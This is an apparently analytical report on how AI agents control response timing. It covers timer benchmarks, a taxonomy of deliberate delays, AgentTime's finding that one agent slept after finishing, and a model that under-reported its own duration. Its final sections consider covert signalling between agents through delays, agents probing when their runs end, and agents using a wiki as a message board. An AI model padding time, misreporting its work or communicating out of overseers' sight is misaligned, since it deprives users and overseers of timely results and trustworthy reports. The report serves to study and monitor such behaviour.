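| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After the worked solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| After the worked solutions and ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| After the full method (TimelyLM-8B) | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 43.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 34.0% |

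Most of the improvement came from the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with the time-based reward added a little more on two of the three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers without regard to time, undid some or all of what the model had learned. If this also happens in larger models, a developer could accidentally weaken an agent's timing while training it for accuracy.

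Models that checked the timer still often missed the time limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 and TimelyLM-8B both used it on every problem, but DeepSeek finished only a third of the AIME problems in time. TimelyLM-8B finished 53% in time, but its accuracy was the same as DeepSeek's, at 33%. GPT-5.1 used the timer on just 8% of the GPQA and MATH problems and mostly tried to save time by reasoning briefly.

TimelyLM-8B also reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the reasoning of the untrained Qwen models grew only slightly. But it didn't learn to fill a requested period. In one published example, it had up to 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer at 0.54 seconds, solved the problem, and checked again at 1.36 seconds. It then wrote a short summary and the answer, and gave its total duration as 1.36 seconds. That figure leaves out the time it spent writing after the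 second check, which is also the time that makes Astra late. The omission did no harm here because the model had almost 4 seconds to spare.

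## When a delay counts as deliberate

When Astra is asked to work for 20 minutes and takes almost exactly that long, the reason is obvious. Most delays come without such a request. If an agent doesn't respond for ten minutes, the server may be overloaded, the problem may be hard, or the agent may have decided to wait.

A delay is deliberate if the agent acts as it does because of the time the action takes. One way to check is to imagine that the action took no time. Running a test suite would still show whether the code works, but a sleep call would achieve nothing. The definition only concerns what an agent's behaviour depends on, so it doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

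### Four kinds of delay

| Kind | What determines its length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving delay | The provider's machines, other users' traffic and the network | A request waits in a queue |
| By-product of work | How much work the agent does on the task | An agent debugs a program for an hour |
| Requested delay | A user's instruction about timing | A user asks for a reminder in 20 minutes |
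| Chosen delay | The agent's own decision about timing | An agent decides to check a build again in ten minutes |

Requested and chosen delays are both deliberate, but they differ in who decides the timing. Neither is suspicious in itself, and some developers build agents specifically to choose their own delays. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes ProactiveAgent, an open-source library whose agent picks how long to sleep, then wakes up and decides whether to say anything. A new message from the user ends the sleep early.

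One run can contain several kinds of delay. An agent asked to take ten minutes might work for six, wait one for a slow server and sleep for three. Classifying each stretch separately is more accurate than giving the whole run one label.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these kinds apart:

1. Does the delay change when the requested timing changes?
2. Did the agent make an explicit wait call?
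3. Does the transcript state a reason for the delay?
4. Would the work have taken that long anyway?

The best way to identify a requested delay is to vary the request and keep the rest of the prompt the same. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks with differently worded descriptions. Cutting a full description down to a short user story increased token use by 30% on average and by 115% on one task. A vaguer prompt can therefore slow an agent down without any decision about timing. If a delay doesn't change with the request, the agent may still have chosen it for another reason.

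A wait call is strong evidence that a delay was deliberate, because waiting is all the call does, but it doesn't show who wanted the delay or why. An agent can also delay its response by writing, reasoning or checking something again, so the absence of a wait call is only weak evidence that a delay wasn't deliberate.

A model's stated reasons are most useful when it writes them before the delay, as it does when it schedules its next wake-up in Claude Code. They can still be misleading. In the chemistry run described earlier, Fable said it wanted to pace itself to 75 seconds, but it had already been thinking for ten minutes. Fable was probably aiming for 75 seconds, but its statement does little to explain why it was late.

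Judging how long the work would have taken anyway requires a baseline, ideally from several runs of the same task with no timing instruction. When Smékal repeated identical runs, the typical spread in token use was a factor of 1.34. If token use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one run in six would use at least 1.34 times the typical amount, and about one in a hundred would use at least twice as much. A run of double the usual length would then be fairly good evidence that something unusual had happened. But Smékal also cites research in which identical runs differed by up to 30 times, so on some tasks even a very long run may be ordinary. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that ten runs with the same prompt and code differed widely, most of all in how much the agent reasoned and how many files it read.

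Token counts help identify serving delays. Suppose a response that usually takes 10 seconds takes 60. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens instead of its usual 500, the extra time came from writing. If it wrote only 500, the service was slow. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), heavier traffic on a server added 48 seconds to the response time of an answer with reasoning. A separate test of the server's capacity found that load lengthened generation time more than queueing time, so a long wait for the first token isn't the only sign of a busy server.

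### The tests applied to AgentTime

*AgentTime* reviewed the transcripts of its duration-following runs to see how agents used the time they were given. It classified the agent in an on-time run as working if the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a job that the task needed was running. In the other on-time runs, the agent either re-checked earlier work or made explicit sleep calls after appearing to finish.

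Of Astra's 49 on-time runs on tasks with tools, 11 counted as working, 24 as re-checking and 14 as sleeping. Sol slept at the end of 3 of its 13 such runs. A larger set of 158 classifiable Astra transcripts, which also included exam questions, had 74 re-checking runs (47%) and 14 sleeping runs (9%). Both sets have 14 sleeping runs, so Astra apparently never slept during the exam questions. That is weak evidence of its preferences, because its only tool there was a clock.

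The 14 sleeping runs clearly pass three of the tests. Astra's runtime closely followed the requested duration, the transcripts contain explicit wait calls, and the work appeared to be finished. The delays were therefore deliberate. The user had set their length but had asked the agent to work for the full period, not to wait, so it was Astra that decided to sleep for the remaining time. This could be a sensible way to follow the instruction when nothing is left to do, although many users would rather have the answer early.

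A delay can be clearly deliberate even without a sleep call. When asked to take 75 seconds on a science question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept calling the clock until the 75 seconds had passed. The clock couldn't help it answer the question, so these calls are almost as good evidence of deliberate waiting as a sleep call would be.

All four of Fable's on-time runs with tools counted as working. But Fable's runtimes barely changed with the requested time on most tasks, so these four runs may have been on time only because the work happened to take about as long as the user had asked for. They don't necessarily show that Fable behaved better than Astra.

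These counts are rough. Most of the on-time runs with tools came from three of the 18 benchmarks. The classification also depends heavily on the end of a run, so an agent that slept halfway through and then improved its result would count as working. The researchers replaced seven labels that contradicted the measured runtimes.

### Why re-checking is ambiguous

An agent that runs its tests again may be looking for mistakes, filling time, or both. *AgentTime* asked agents to use the whole period to complete the task as well as they could, and re-checking is a reasonable way to follow that instruction.

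Much of the extra time seems to have achieved little. *AgentTime* compared each task's score at the longest requested duration, typically 16 times the shortest, with its score at the shortest. For each agent, the score was the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and higher on only about a quarter. But an unchanged score doesn't show that the agent was only filling time. Some tasks are pass or fail, so an agent that already had the right answer couldn't improve its score, and it may not have known the answer was right. Extra time can also raise scores a lot, as on one computer-use task where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

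Agents also repeat actions when nobody has mentioned time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared several runs of the same coding problems and found that the expensive runs tended to involve viewing and editing the same file repeatedly. Microsoft describes agents that keep reloading a web page while waiting for something to happen, as though reloading could cause it. These agents should have waited, and their repeated checks come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a decision to delay.

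One way to separate these explanations would be to count the checks in runs with no requested duration, then in runs with increasingly long requested durations. If an agent normally checks its answer twice but does so 15 times when asked to take 20 minutes, most of the additional checks are a response to the request, though they could still be useful.

### Why silence doesn't mean that an agent has stopped

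A gap in the visible output is even harder to interpret, because much of a model's reasoning is hidden. On one set of questions in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 at high effort took a median of 22.3 seconds to produce its first visible token, and it was probably reasoning for most of that time.

Turning on the display of reasoning only partly solves this. Anthropic shows developers a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the original text, and many of its models return no summary by default. Customers pay for the reasoning either way, so the number of output tokens billed won't match the number visible in the response, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. If the bill includes thousands of tokens that the user never saw, the model was generating text during the delay.

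Queues also delay responses. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) reports one configuration in which the median wait for the first token was 0.52 seconds, but one request in twenty waited at least 12.5 seconds. An observer who measured only the delay couldn't tell such a wait from a short period of reasoning.

### What logs record

The person running an agent usually has much better evidence than an outside observer. Claude Code, for instance, can export an activity log if an administrator turns this on. According to Anthropic, the log timestamps every event and records the name and running time of each tool, and the duration, output tokens and effort level of each successful model request. With another setting, the log includes the exact command, so a sleep command appears with its duration. Optional traces also separate a tool's running time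 from time spent waiting for the user's permission, so the user's delay isn't mistaken for the agent's.

Other harnesses can keep similar records. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has fields for the name of each tool and the number of output tokens. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that every coding agent it tested reported reasoning tokens separately from other output.

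| Means of delay | What the log can show | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Wait call | The tool, its running time and often the requested wait | Why the agent waited |
| Longer answer | The text and its token count | Whether the extra text was meant to take time |
| Longer reasoning | The token count and duration of the request | Whether the reasoning was useful |
| Repeated checks | Each call, with its timestamp and running time | Whether the agent expected to learn anything |
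| Slow serving | A long request with an ordinary token count | Whether the time went to queueing or generation |

Wait calls leave the clearest record of a deliberate delay. Token counts and timestamps are just as reliable, but they only measure how much the model wrote and when.

Longer reasoning is the hardest to interpret. Claude Code's log omits the text of the model's reasoning, so an administrator can see that a request used 10,000 tokens but not how the model used them. Even the full text might not show whether the delay was deliberate, because a model can also reason at length when a problem is difficult. Repeated checks are easier to examine because each one appears in the log, but their purpose is often unclear for the reasons above. In both cases, comparing many runs with different timing instructions is more informative than studying one run closely.

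### Could agents convey information through delays?

If agents can control when they respond, they might be able to convey information to each other through their timing. In general terms, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent can vary its delay.
2. The variation exceeds the background noise.
3. Another agent can observe the variation.
4. The agents are disposed to use it to convey information.

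All four premises have to hold for the same agents in the same setting. The evidence is strong for the first, partial for the second and third, and almost absent for the fourth.

Astra's results show that at least one current agent can vary its runtime quite precisely, over periods of a minute or more, when a user asks for a particular duration. The experiments weren't designed to test whether an agent would vary its timing for its own purposes.

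**Exceeding the noise.** A change in latency of several minutes is larger than most of the serving delays described here, but a change of a few seconds might not be. The noise also depends on the deployment. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that latency varied less on machines reserved for one customer than on shared ones. The time an agent spends on ordinary work can also easily vary by minutes. The studies of serving delays measured how much those delays vary but didn't test whether an observer could tell a deliberate delay apart from that variation.

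Some systems let one agent notice when another finishes. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), for example, an agent can sleep until another returns its result, an ordinary way to coordinate work. Noticing that a result has arrived is much easier than working out what its timing means. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents adapt their advice after a long break in a conversation. The agents could find out the current time but often failed to use it. This is some evidence against the premise that agents can interpret each other's delays, although the agents in that study were interpreting dated records, not response times.

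None of the timing experiments tested whether agents are disposed to communicate through delays. Fortune (2026) reported independent researchers' findings that OpenAI agents had used a public wiki as a message board. Those findings are relevant to whether agents share information, but not to whether they would do so through timing. Communicating through delays would also require the second agent to treat a delay as meaningful, instead of assuming that the first agent was busy or the server was slow.

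*AgentTime* calls control over runtime dual-use and treats this as an emerging safety concern. Such control makes agents easier to direct, because a user can give one an hour to work and expect it to use the hour. But the paper also cites a public investigation into agents that had tried to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

The paper says of its own results that "neither an early return nor explicit sleeping is evidence of monitor evasion." This fits the transcripts, in which a user had asked the sleeping agents to continue for a set time, giving them a simple reason to wait. The paper recommends testing whether such behaviour predicts how agents act under oversight, and whether agents tell users when they finish early or wait.
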